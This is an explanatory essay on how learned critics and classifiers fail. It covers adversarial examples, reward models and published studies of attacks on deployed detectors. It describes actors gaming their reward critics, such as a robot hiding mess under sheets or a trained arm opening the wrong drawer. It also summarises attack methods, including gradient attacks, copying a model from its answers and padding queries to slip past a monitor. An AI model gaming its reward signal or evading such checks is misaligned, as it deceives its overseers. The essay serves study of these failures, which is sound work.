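# How rare is deliberate manipulation of learned classifiers, and how far can learned critics be relied upon?

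## What is a learned critic, and what counts as manipulating it?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. An image classifier takes the colour values of a picture's pixels and returns a number for each category, such as 0.97 for "cat" and 0.02 for "dog". The numbers are usually between 0 and 1, and engineers read them as probabilities. The classifier learns from pictures that people have already labelled, rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers run these pictures through a network with adjustable numerical weights, and shift the weights a little each time so that the right label gets a higher number. A good classifier also labels most new photographs correctly. The research nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the best accuracy then reached on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled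 photographs, was 91.0%. A classifier with one of the stronger defences of the time labelled 74% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 43% once an attacker could make small changes to the pixels. An input chosen to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

A learned critic is a trained model whose scores for states, plans or outputs guide what another system, the actor, does or learns. A critic may be the same kind of network as an image classifier, but its scores affect what it scores later, because the actor uses them to choose what to do next. By contrast, when a photo library uses a classifier's output to file a picture, the picture doesn't change.

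Critics come in three common forms. One is the value function of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error at earning a numerical reward. Reward often comes late, so the program also learns to estimate how much of it will follow from a given situation *s*:

V(*s*) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

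A reward model supplies the reward itself. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general scheme, in which a user gives feedback on behaviour, a model learns from the feedback what the user intends, and a reinforcement-learning agent trains on the model's scores. The scheme was meant for tasks such as answering emails, which, unlike video games, have no built-in score. In the narrower, now familiar sense, a reward model is a learned critic trained on human or AI preferences, such as judgements about which of two answers is better, and used to train a language model.

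The remaining form is the language-model judge, which needs no training specific to grading. A developer gives a general-purpose language model a written instruction to grade another system's output, and uses the grade to rank answers, to discard bad ones, or as a reward.

### The actor-critic loop

Suppose a robot tidies rooms, similar to the fictional office cleaner in Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An engineer collects a few thousand photographs of rooms, people label each one "tidy" or "untidy", and a classifier learns to output *p*, the estimated probability that the room in a picture is tidy. The classifier then scores images from the robot's camera, and *p* determines the robot's reward.

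Roboticists build systems like this. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues trained a robot to arrange objects, shelve books and drape cloth in one to four hours of practice, using a classifier's output as the reward. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an operator steered the robot by hand and clicked a button at the moment of success. Images from those moments became the classifier's positive examples, and the rest became negatives. *PAKT* (2026) describes a separate classifier for each of four assembly jobs, with a reward of 1 when the classifier's output exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

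For the tidying robot, one turn of the training loop goes as follows.

1. The camera takes a picture, *s*.
2. The actor, a network that turns pictures into movements, picks a movement: lifting a shirt off the floor, say.
3. The camera takes a new picture, *s′*, and the classifier scores it. Singh and colleagues set the reward to r = log *p*, which is close to 0 for a room that looks tidy and strongly negative for one that does not.
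4. The algorithm compares the value function's earlier forecast with what followed, by computing δ = r + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*). A positive δ means that things went better than forecast.
5. The algorithm adjusts the value function to shrink the error. It also adjusts the actor, so that a movement with a positive δ becomes more likely in similar situations and a movement with a negative δ less likely.

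Then the loop starts again, and it may run tens of thousands of times. (Singh and colleagues used a variant whose value function scores a picture and a movement together and learns from a store of past steps. The logic is the same.)

The two learned critics here are the classifier, which scores the current picture, and the value function, which forecasts the classifier's future scores. Textbooks use "critic" only for the value function, but the wider usage is reasonable because a value function that learns from a classifier's scores also learns the classifier's mistakes.

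A critic can also steer a system without training it. In the simplest arrangement described in Seth Herd's *Steering subsystems* (2023), the critic's estimate only trains the actor. In another, the system predicts the outcomes of several possible actions and takes the one whose outcome the critic rates highest, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does when it looks some moves ahead. A tidying robot like this would predict the picture each plan leads to, score the pictures and carry out the plan with the highest score.

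Herd hopes that a critic could be used to steer what an AI system pursues. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, he proposes prompting a system to think about, for instance, helping people get what they want, and then raising the value its critic assigns to whatever representations are active at that moment. He expects this to be simpler than deciphering the rest of the network. He grants that it would leave open what to ask for and whether the system's values would later shift. One commenter doubted that such an open-ended critic could work at all, because it would be too easy to short-circuit, much as heroin short-circuits human reward.

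### Honest mistakes and exploits

Suppose a householder has draped white dust sheets over everything in a room before the painters come. The critic was trained on no photographs like this, and it scores the room 0.95 even though there are heaps of clothes and dirty plates under the sheets. The score is wrong, but this isn't manipulation, because the householder put the sheets there for the painters and wasn't thinking about the score. As a result, the robot leaves that one room alone.

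Suppose the robot once dragged a sheet over a pile of clothes by accident, got a high reward, and after many rounds of training covers every mess it finds. The picture could be identical to the householder's. Amodei and colleagues listed this among the ways their office-cleaning robot might go wrong, along with shutting off its vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess. A cruder version is a robot that holds a poster of a tidy room in front of its camera.

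An exploit is an input or behaviour with a high proxy score (what the critic reports) but low true quality (what its designers wanted it to measure). The sheeted room is an exploit in both stories, but the critic is manipulated only in the second, where the sheets went up because of the score. Whether an input is manipulation depends on how it came about, which may be impossible to tell from the input itself. Manipulation also doesn't require intent, since the robot that covers messes can manipulate a critic without having any concept of one.

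The loop described above shows how little manipulation requires. With γ = 0.9, V(*s*) = −10 and V(*s′*) = −9.5, if lifting the shirt brings *p* to 0.5, then r is −0.69 and δ is 0.76, so shirt-lifting becomes more likely. If the poster brings *p* to 0.99 and the forecast V(*s′*) is the same, then r is −0.01 and δ is 1.44, so the update favours the poster nearly twice as strongly.

False negatives do less harm than false positives. Singh and colleagues observe that a policy trained towards high scores exploits false positives, never false negatives. If the critic wrongly classifies a tidy room as untidy, the robot just earns less reward than it should. Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) are consistent with this. As the rate of wrong rewards rose, false positives hurt learning considerably more than false negatives did. A critic's overall accuracy is therefore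 a poor guide to how reliable it will be as a reward, because it combines both kinds of error.

What an actor can present to its critic also matters. Most research on adversarial examples lets the attacker write any input, but Leike and colleagues point out that an agent has to find a way to produce the misleading observations in its environment. The tidying robot cannot set individual pixels, so it needs a sheet or a poster. This limit is somewhat reassuring for robotics, but less so for language models, because the reward model reads the text they write.

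Tampering with the critic itself is a separate problem. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes an agent that alters its reward function from one that feeds the function false input. Its hypothetical example of false input is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and so appears to have arrived. The poster is also false input. It would fool a person looking through the same camera, so a second camera might help more than a better classifier. A robot that overwrote the stored score would be more a problem of computer security than of the critic's judgment, because it would succeed however accurate the critic was.

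### The argument from image classifiers

Leike and colleagues based their hopes for reward modelling partly on a comparison with vision. Machine learning can pick up a concept as fuzzy as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled data, so it seems reasonable to expect that it can pick up what a user intends. They knew about adversarial examples, and called them "relevant but not contradictory" to the claim. Spelled out and extended to critics in general, the argument looks like this:

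1. Image classifiers work well in practice, although adversarial examples exist.
2. Adversarial examples seldom appear unless someone or something searches for them.
3. A learned critic is a classifier of outcomes.
4. So people can rely on a learned critic unless something searches for its errors.

Premise 1 is hardly in dispute for ordinary photographs. The following sections test premise 2, that failures stay rare without a search, and premise 3, that a critic resembles a classifier in the respects that matter. The "unless" in the conclusion is important because using a critic may itself amount to a search. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, warns that a reinforcement-learning algorithm rewarded by a classifier can discover "adversarial" states that fool the classifier. People disagree about whether that makes the actor an adversary of its critic.

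The search can come from an outside person, a training process or a planner. If a letting agency pays its cleaners according to the tidiness critic's score and a cleaner sends in last week's photograph, that is an attack in the everyday sense. A training process has no such purpose, and FAR.AI remarks that the "adversary" may in practice be a fairly stupid optimiser, such as the routine that adjusts a network's weights. Training reinforces whatever scored well, so the robot must hit on the dust sheet by chance before training can make it a habit. A planner that can predict what the camera would show with a poster in front of it can choose the poster on the first day, without having tried it first. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that a capable planner would actively search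 for such anomalies in its critic.

These searches differ in strength as well as origin. Optimisation pressure is how strongly inputs are selected for their score, compared with the base distribution. The base distribution is the inputs that arise before anything selects for score. If the robot only logs its scores, there is no pressure. Choosing the better-scoring of two plans applies a little, and tens of thousands of training steps can apply a great deal.

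### Three meanings of "rare"

People who call exploits rare can mean three different things. They may mean that exploits are a small share of the base distribution. For example, perhaps one in ten thousand photographs of ordinary rooms fools the tidiness critic. They may mean that exploits are a small share of what a deployed system receives, which depends on who is sending the inputs. If one cleaner in fifty learns the trick with the old photograph and uses it every day, 2% of the letting agency's pictures are exploits, whatever the rate among ordinary rooms. Or they may mean that an input selected for its score is unlikely to be an exploit. If one plan in ten thousand is an exploit, a planner that compares ten thousand plans will come across one on average, and will choose it if it outscores the other plans.

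Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured how often a simulated robot arm opened the wrong drawer before and after training against a learned critic. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the critic, Robometer, scored camera frames of each attempt. Before this training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures also rose, from 8.3% of trials before training against Robometer to 24.2% after.

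Robometer had looked reliable beforehand, scoring a random success from the untrained arm above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the rate was only 54%, barely better than chance. The average was higher because in most failures the arm achieved little, which made them easy to tell from successes.

The drawer failure started at 14%, which is not rare in any of the three senses, so the result provides little evidence about one-in-a-million errors. It does show that a failure's share before selection does not determine its share afterward. Luo and colleagues attribute the growth to competition: an outcome becomes more frequent when it scores above the attempts it can replace, even if true successes score higher still. Before any training, they used this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements in a stacking task would lead the arm to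 stack the wrong cube more often. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

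## How can a classifier's failures be rare and yet close to almost every input?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described adversarial examples in neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They started from an image that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce it. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. The network labelled every picture in one set of altered photographs an ostrich, though a person could hardly tell them from the originals.

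Random changes were far less harmful than chosen ones. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) brought accuracy down to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in two of the same networks. Even noise of size 1, which made the digits hard for a person to read, left accuracy at 51%.

A network could do well on new test images yet fail on near-copies of them, which was puzzling. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs have "extremely low probability", and so almost never appear in a test set, but are dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers, so one lies near virtually every test case. They said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

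*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes the comparison exact with a toy classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, yet every test case has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The example does not explain why training would produce such a pattern, and the next explanation did not rely on one.

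### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that finding an adversarial example can take a single step. Training a network involves computing how its error would change if each weight changed slightly. The same routine can compute how the error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and the attack uses that:

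*x′* = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *J* the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient ∇ₓ *J* is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

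In the best-known example, an ImageNet classifier called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one step with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, with a much larger ε, 0.25, the attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

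The attack works because many small effects add up. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, and the weights have average size *a*. If every value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε*an*, which grows in proportion to *n*. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of *n*. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, the square root of which is about 388. With weights of equal size, the directed change therefore has about 388 times the effect of a typical random one, though both move every value by ε.

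Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they enlarged the change to an input along the attack direction, the wrong label persisted over a wide range of sizes. They concluded that the errors filled broad regions rather than fine pockets, so the comparison with rational numbers was wrong. These broad regions also help to explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks. Szegedy and colleagues had trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Changes computed for the first, once enlarged to size 0.1, fooled the second 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. If networks trained on similar data learn similar weights, similar directions will mislead them.

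However, real networks are only roughly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output exactly along straight lines through the input space, and found that the output bends more often along the attack direction than along random ones. This refutes the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. The attack still works, because the gradient only has to point roughly towards an error.

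### The distance to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) turns "rare" and "near" into quantities that can be compared. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly but gets a share *m* of its noisy copies wrong. Each copy is made by adding Gaussian noise of size *s*, meaning an independent random number with standard deviation *s* for each pixel value. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, at distance *d* from the image.

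Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part is a single random number with standard deviation *s*, however many pixels there are. It exceeds *d* with probability Φ(−*d*/*s*), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. Setting this equal to *m* and solving gives

*d* = −*s* Φ⁻¹(*m*)

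(Φ⁻¹ is negative for any share below a half, so the distance comes out positive.)

The formula does not include the number of pixels, but that number affects how far noise moves an image. A typical noisy copy lies *s*√*n* from the original, where *n* is the number of dimensions. In their example, *s* is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, which puts the nearest error 0.23 from the original. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy lies only 0.17 away, so the error is farther than the noise usually reaches, as intuition suggests. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the error.

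For the 224-by-224 image, where a typical noisy copy lies about 388*s* away, the contrast is larger still.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise distance divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33*s* | 167 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75*s* | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00*s* | 65 |

From the first row to the second, errors become ten thousand times rarer, but the distance only about doubles. These distances are small. If *s* = 0.1, the error rate is 1%, and every pixel value matters equally to the boundary, then changing about 23,000 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each, out of 255, is enough to cross it.

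Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which the classifier erred 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with a many-step version of the gradient attack. Most results were close to the flat-boundary prediction. For example, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as miniature poodles. The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be 0.246 away from the original photograph, and the attack found one at 0.189. The noisy copies were about 31 away. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

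One exception was an MNIST network trained to resist small changes. It did resist them, but it correctly classified only 78.2% of images with heavy Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. So for clean images, the formula fits most of the networks tested but does not always hold.

If a share *m* of the noisy copies are errors, and *m* is below one half, then a theorem guarantees that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −*s* Φ⁻¹(*m*), whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as any shape can. The theorem doesn't bound the distance from the clean photograph at the center, which might be unusually far from any error. It also applies only to Gaussian noise, whose geometry is known exactly, and not to the distribution of natural photographs. Other researchers have proved similar bounds, though typically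 for artificial distributions.

With noise of size 0.6, a classifier's error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest errors could typically be more than 5 units away. A change of that size to an ImageNet picture is still barely visible. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, does move errors farther away, mostly by lowering the error rate in noise.

### Why chance misses what a search finds

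Suppose the nearest error is 2.33*s* away and the input moves exactly that far in a random direction. In 150,528 dimensions, almost all of that movement is parallel to the boundary, and it typically covers about 1/388 of the distance to the boundary. Large noise causes an error 1% of the time only because it moves the input 167 times as far. Halving the noise leaves the boundary where it is but cuts the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

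Rarity also slows a random search far more than a directed one. Someone who tries noisy copies at random needs about 100 attempts to find a one-in-100 error and about a million to find a one-in-a-million error. In the flat case, following the gradient reaches either error in one step, though the step to the rarer error is twice as long. This is the main reason a low error rate offers so little protection against a directed search.

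Failures are rare only among inputs that resemble the training data. Among all possible arrangements of pixels, most inputs produce failures. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of pure noise, it assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98.35% of them.

An attacker can also search for a classifier's failures without using gradients. Suppose the classifier is right 99% of the time, and the attacker has another that is right 99.9% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The attacker runs both on ordinary inputs and, without labelling any by hand, keeps those on which they disagree. Only the weaker model is wrong on 0.01 × 0.999, or about 1%, of inputs, and only the stronger is wrong on 0.001 × 0.99, or about 0.1%. The models therefore disagree on about one in 91 inputs, and the weaker one is wrong in about 10 of every 11 disagreements.

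Real models do not err independently, but this may not help the defender much. If the weaker model made all of the stronger model's mistakes, with the same wrong answers, the two would disagree on 0.9% of inputs, and the weaker model would be wrong on all of them. The attacker would miss only the errors that both models share. These inputs could be called ordinary mistakes rather than adversarial examples, since they may be nowhere near any correctly labelled picture and some people reserve the term for small changes. The distinction matters little for a learned critic, because an actor has no reason to stay near a particular picture. On this argument, an actor could exploit any remaining error, and preventing that would require a classifier that is never wrong.

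### Failures in unaltered photographs

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that fool classifiers. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet categories from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users had already labelled them. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each picture, and deleted the picture if either version got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. From these, they limited how often any one confusion could appear and chose 80 clear pictures by hand.

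A newly trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2.17% of the images in the finished set, called ImageNet-A. Classifiers usually reach 90% or more on the standard test pictures of the same categories, and the researchers estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Models not used in the filtering also failed. Many of the mistakes came from backgrounds and associated objects. For example, the classifiers mistook hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds and associated snow with shovels. The predicted label for a swimming alligator changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel across successive frames of one scene. A model trained to resist small pixel changes did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 1.68%.

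The 2.17% figure comes from deliberately selected photographs, so it doesn't show how often ResNet-50 fails in daily use. The dragonfly count before hand-picking is more informative. Roughly a ninth of the photographs from a wildlife site remained after a filter removed any that were classified correctly from even one crop. Some of those were probably mislabelled or unclear, but failure on these pictures was not rare. ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple close-ups, so the claim that classifiers work well on ordinary photographs depends a good deal on whose photographs count as ordinary.

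Accuracy on ImageNet-A has risen steeply since then. *DINOv3* (2025) lists 83.8% for ViT-22B, a very large classifier from 2023, and reports better results for three newer image models: Perception Encoder, DINOv3 itself and SigLIP 2, in that order. The test procedure for ViT-22B differed slightly. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model averaged 86.6% over six ImageNet test sets, including ImageNet-A. So the best models of 2025 were at most about six points below the estimate for people. This is real progress on backgrounds and odd viewpoints, but ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an older network misclassified. Applying the same filter to a current model would presumably select different photographs.

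Models from 2026 still lose accuracy when the inputs change. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and folding problems. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the benchmark's standard distribution to 80.6% on a shifted one, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. Neither model had trained on the benchmark, so the drops may be partly because the shifted puzzles are harder.

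Ford and colleagues came across a clearer case by accident. A classifier trained on noisy images correctly labelled 57% of ImageNet pictures with the heaviest noise, but only 10% in a published version of the same test whose files had been through JPEG compression. A person can hardly see the difference. The compression altered every image in the set, though nobody had chosen it to fool a classifier.

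### Features that people don't see

The geometry explains how near the errors are, but not why training puts the boundary there. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns in the data that predict the correct label very well but are brittle and make no sense to people. They found these features throughout standard datasets. On this view, a classifier that uses them meets the standard it was trained on. It has learned a real pattern in photographs of cats, for example, but a tiny change to the pixels can remove that pattern or replace it with one typical of dogs.

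Goodfellow and colleagues had judged such classifiers more harshly, comparing them to a Potemkin village, a facade that looks sound only from where visitors are likely to stand. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical treatment, agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that the features are more than accidents of one training set, because they also predict labels on new, natural images. People may miss them because their eyesight is less sharp, or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread over a whole picture. The same work cites an experiment in which people guessed the computer's label for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance, so the features may be less alien than they seem. The question is still open, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which a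 network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, higher accuracy alone will not remove the problem, because training for accuracy rewards the use of any predictive feature. A critic that scores tidiness might rely on a faint texture that bare floors give to photographs. It would score ordinary rooms correctly because the texture really does predict tidiness. Its designers would discover this reliance only when the texture appeared in a picture without a tidy room, and even then they might see nothing odd in the picture.

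### What a low failure rate guarantees

Suppose the tidiness critic wrongly passes one in a million photographs of ordinary rooms. If the robot only logs the critic's scores and takes 1,000 photographs a day, its owner can expect one false pass in about 1,000 days. This low error rate is useful, and it holds even if a tiny change to any photograph could produce an error, because camera noise and changing light almost never alter a picture in exactly the way required. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester needs about three million independently drawn photographs with no false passes.

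The guarantee covers only pictures drawn independently from the distribution that the tester sampled. It could stop holding after a software update that compresses the images differently, even if no one is trying to fool the critic. It also doesn't cover pictures selected for their score. If the selection follows the critic's gradient, the one-in-a-million failure rate mainly determines how far a picture must be changed to reach a failure.

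## How often are deployed classifiers attacked, and by what means?

People search for a classifier's mistakes mainly when they can gain from them. Few people have a reason to attack an app that names birds, but fraudsters try every day to get past a filter that protects a bank's customers.

Most academic work on attacks concerns methods that compute gradients, as in the panda example. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined whether anyone outside research uses such methods, after people from industry at a seminar on machine-learning security kept remarking that real attackers guess. The researchers, four of whom worked for Meta, Norton or the security company Robust Intelligence, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems. They found no incident that they could trace to adversarial examples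 or gradients. They then studied a phishing detector, Facebook's spam filter and a public contest in detail.

### A phishing detector, a spam filter and a contest

A phishing page imitates a well-known site so that visitors will type in their passwords. A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its deployed phishing detector, which used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing samples fell so close to the detector's boundary between "phishing" and "legitimate" that human experts had to sort them.

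Apruzzese and colleagues went through these samples by hand to find out what had confused the detector. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. They studied a small subset of the rest more closely and found tricks that have been around for decades. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a critical review of research on such attacks, gives blurring, cropping and misspelling as examples. Apruzzese and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had used gradients, and they attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

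The figure of 9,000 isn't a rate, because it doesn't show how many pages the detector checked that month. It also isn't a count of deliberate attacks on the detector, because a phisher may produce an unfamiliar page just by copying a new design. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, call the 9,000 "evasions", which implies more intent than the hand inspection found.

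Draganovic and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, also describe how a commercial detector of this kind compares a page with stored images of known brands' sites. If the page is identical to one of them, the detector treats it as the brand's own. Otherwise, it classifies the page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates a brand is high, and as harmless if that confidence is low. Pages in between go into a queue for a person to inspect.

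If the detector in the earlier study used the same kind of queue, the most successful attacks would never have reached it. If a phisher had optimised a page until the detector detected no resemblance to any brand, the page would have passed as harmless and no expert would have looked at it. The inspection is therefore good evidence about attacks that nearly evaded the detector, but weak evidence about those that evaded it completely.

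A phisher also has to fool people, which limits how far a page can depart from the original. Draganovic and colleagues obtained hundreds of screenshots of phishing pages in the middle band, and judged most so poorly made that a visitor would probably get suspicious. They showed a selection to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Most participants recognised the clumsy pages, but some of the better ones deceived most participants, including IT experts.

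The second case study describes the four layers of Facebook's spam filter. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as sending many trial messages to see which get through. Every layer mixes machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The filter's decision draws on several layers and comes after a delay, so spammers may not learn what gave them away, or even that a learned model was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues report that only a small portion of malicious actions gets past the filter, and only with huge effort. A company is unlikely to build four layers against something that seldom happens, although this finding doesn't show how many attacks were attempted.

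The third case was the anti-phishing track of MLSEC, a 2021 contest. According to the organiser's account, CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, contestants received 10 phishing websites and had to get them past 7 learned detectors. They could edit a site's source code as long as the site looked the same in a browser. They scored one point for each detector that gave a site an estimated phishing probability below 0.1, up to a maximum of 70 points. Ties went to the team that had made fewer queries (submissions of an input to see the model's output).

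The winning team used 320 queries, fewer than five for each pairing of a site and a detector, but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first of them to submit. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing and web pages. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort behind an attack, because an attack that needs few queries may take a lot of someone's time. Academic papers rarely consider this. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and only three of those gave any cost in money.

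Two of the researchers continued the work on phishing. In a 2023 Robust Intelligence talk, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, they described 11 evasion tactics that phishers use.

### Malware, face recognition and the MITRE ATLAS list

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. Eykholt and colleagues examined four of its cases, which cover several fields besides phishing.

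- In 2018, two fraudsters in China used photographs of real people and a deepfake app to make lifelike images. With a modified phone that bypassed the camera, they fed these images directly to a face recognition system. They used the resulting false identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices.
- Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint, an email security company, was attaching its spam model's scores to the emails it scanned. They sent in a large number of emails, trained a copy of the model on the scores, and used the copy to design emails that would evade the original.
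- Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector. They submitted information about harmless and malicious files, recorded the detector's answers, trained a copy on them, and found that attacks on the copy also worked on the original.
- Researchers at SpiderSilk found source code and passwords belonging to the face recognition company Clearview AI on a badly configured server. An attacker could have used them to obtain the company's models.

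Eykholt and colleagues see the same pattern in all of these cases. The attacker first gets unlimited feedback from the model, either through a service that answers every query or by obtaining the model itself. The attacker then develops the attack on the model directly, or on a copy in the hope that whatever fools the copy will fool the original. In three of the four cases, the system provided this feedback by design. The reports on those cases apparently did not discuss monitoring users or looking for suspicious query patterns.

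Academic studies of attacks tend to assume that the attacker already has the information the attack requires. Eykholt and colleagues discuss an attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detector. Even the "partial knowledge" version assumes that the employee knows of roughly 30% of the week's access requests, or nearly 25,000, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 requests.

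They also measured how many queries an attack needs. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 image classifier, a gradient attack needed about 7 queries on average and a gradient-free attack about 63. Against a classifier with adversarial training, the averages were 21 and 72. Each attack eventually succeeded in all 100 trials. But successive queries were so similar that a simple monitor, which compared each query with the previous 50, caught most attackers early. An attacker could evade the monitor by mixing in enough innocuous queries, but this would slow the attack.

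The ATLAS list shows that certain attacks are possible and what steps they took, but not how often attacks happen. It includes both real attacks and exercises by security teams, and of these four cases only the tax fraud involved criminals. It also has no denominator, because nobody records how many face recognition systems or spam filters ran for a year without trouble. If the number of entries doubled, attacks might have become more common, or more researchers might simply have written up their demonstrations.

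### What practitioners report

A survey can find incidents that never made the news. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, whom they recruited through their own contacts and online communities. Nearly a quarter were machine-learning engineers, about a fifth were researchers, and about a fifth were data scientists. The most common industries were healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%), and 69% of the participants' organisations were in Europe or the United States.

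Twenty-four participants (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems, and eight of them had seen it happen more than four times. But only five of their replies about what had happened (3.6% of the sample) concerned attacks on machine learning. Nine were empty or too vague to classify, six were data breaches, and four were ordinary security problems such as intruders using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

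Three of the five were cases of evasion, in which an input misleads a trained model. One participant wrote that users sent spam to optimise their job-search strategy. The other two described image recognition errors that led self-driving vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The remaining two were cases of poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from. One description was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees, who were assigned to label training data and felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the work.

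This leaves one fairly clear case of deliberate evasion among 139 people. The true number may be higher, since nobody knows what the nine vague replies referred to. Another incident came up only when Grosse and colleagues asked about a different type of attack. One participant had seen users test comments to learn what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then share what they learned so that others could get past the filters. This is the survey's clearest example from content moderation, and it isn't among the five.

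The survey has other limits. About 40% of participants worked for organisations that were just starting to develop models or had yet to get them into production, so they may have had little for anyone to attack. Even if the sample had been random, five cases in 139 would be compatible with a true share between about 1% and 8%. The survey also counted people who had ever noticed an attack, so it does not measure how many inputs were hostile. About half of the participants thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely, while 17.2% thought it likely.

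### Instructions planted on web pages

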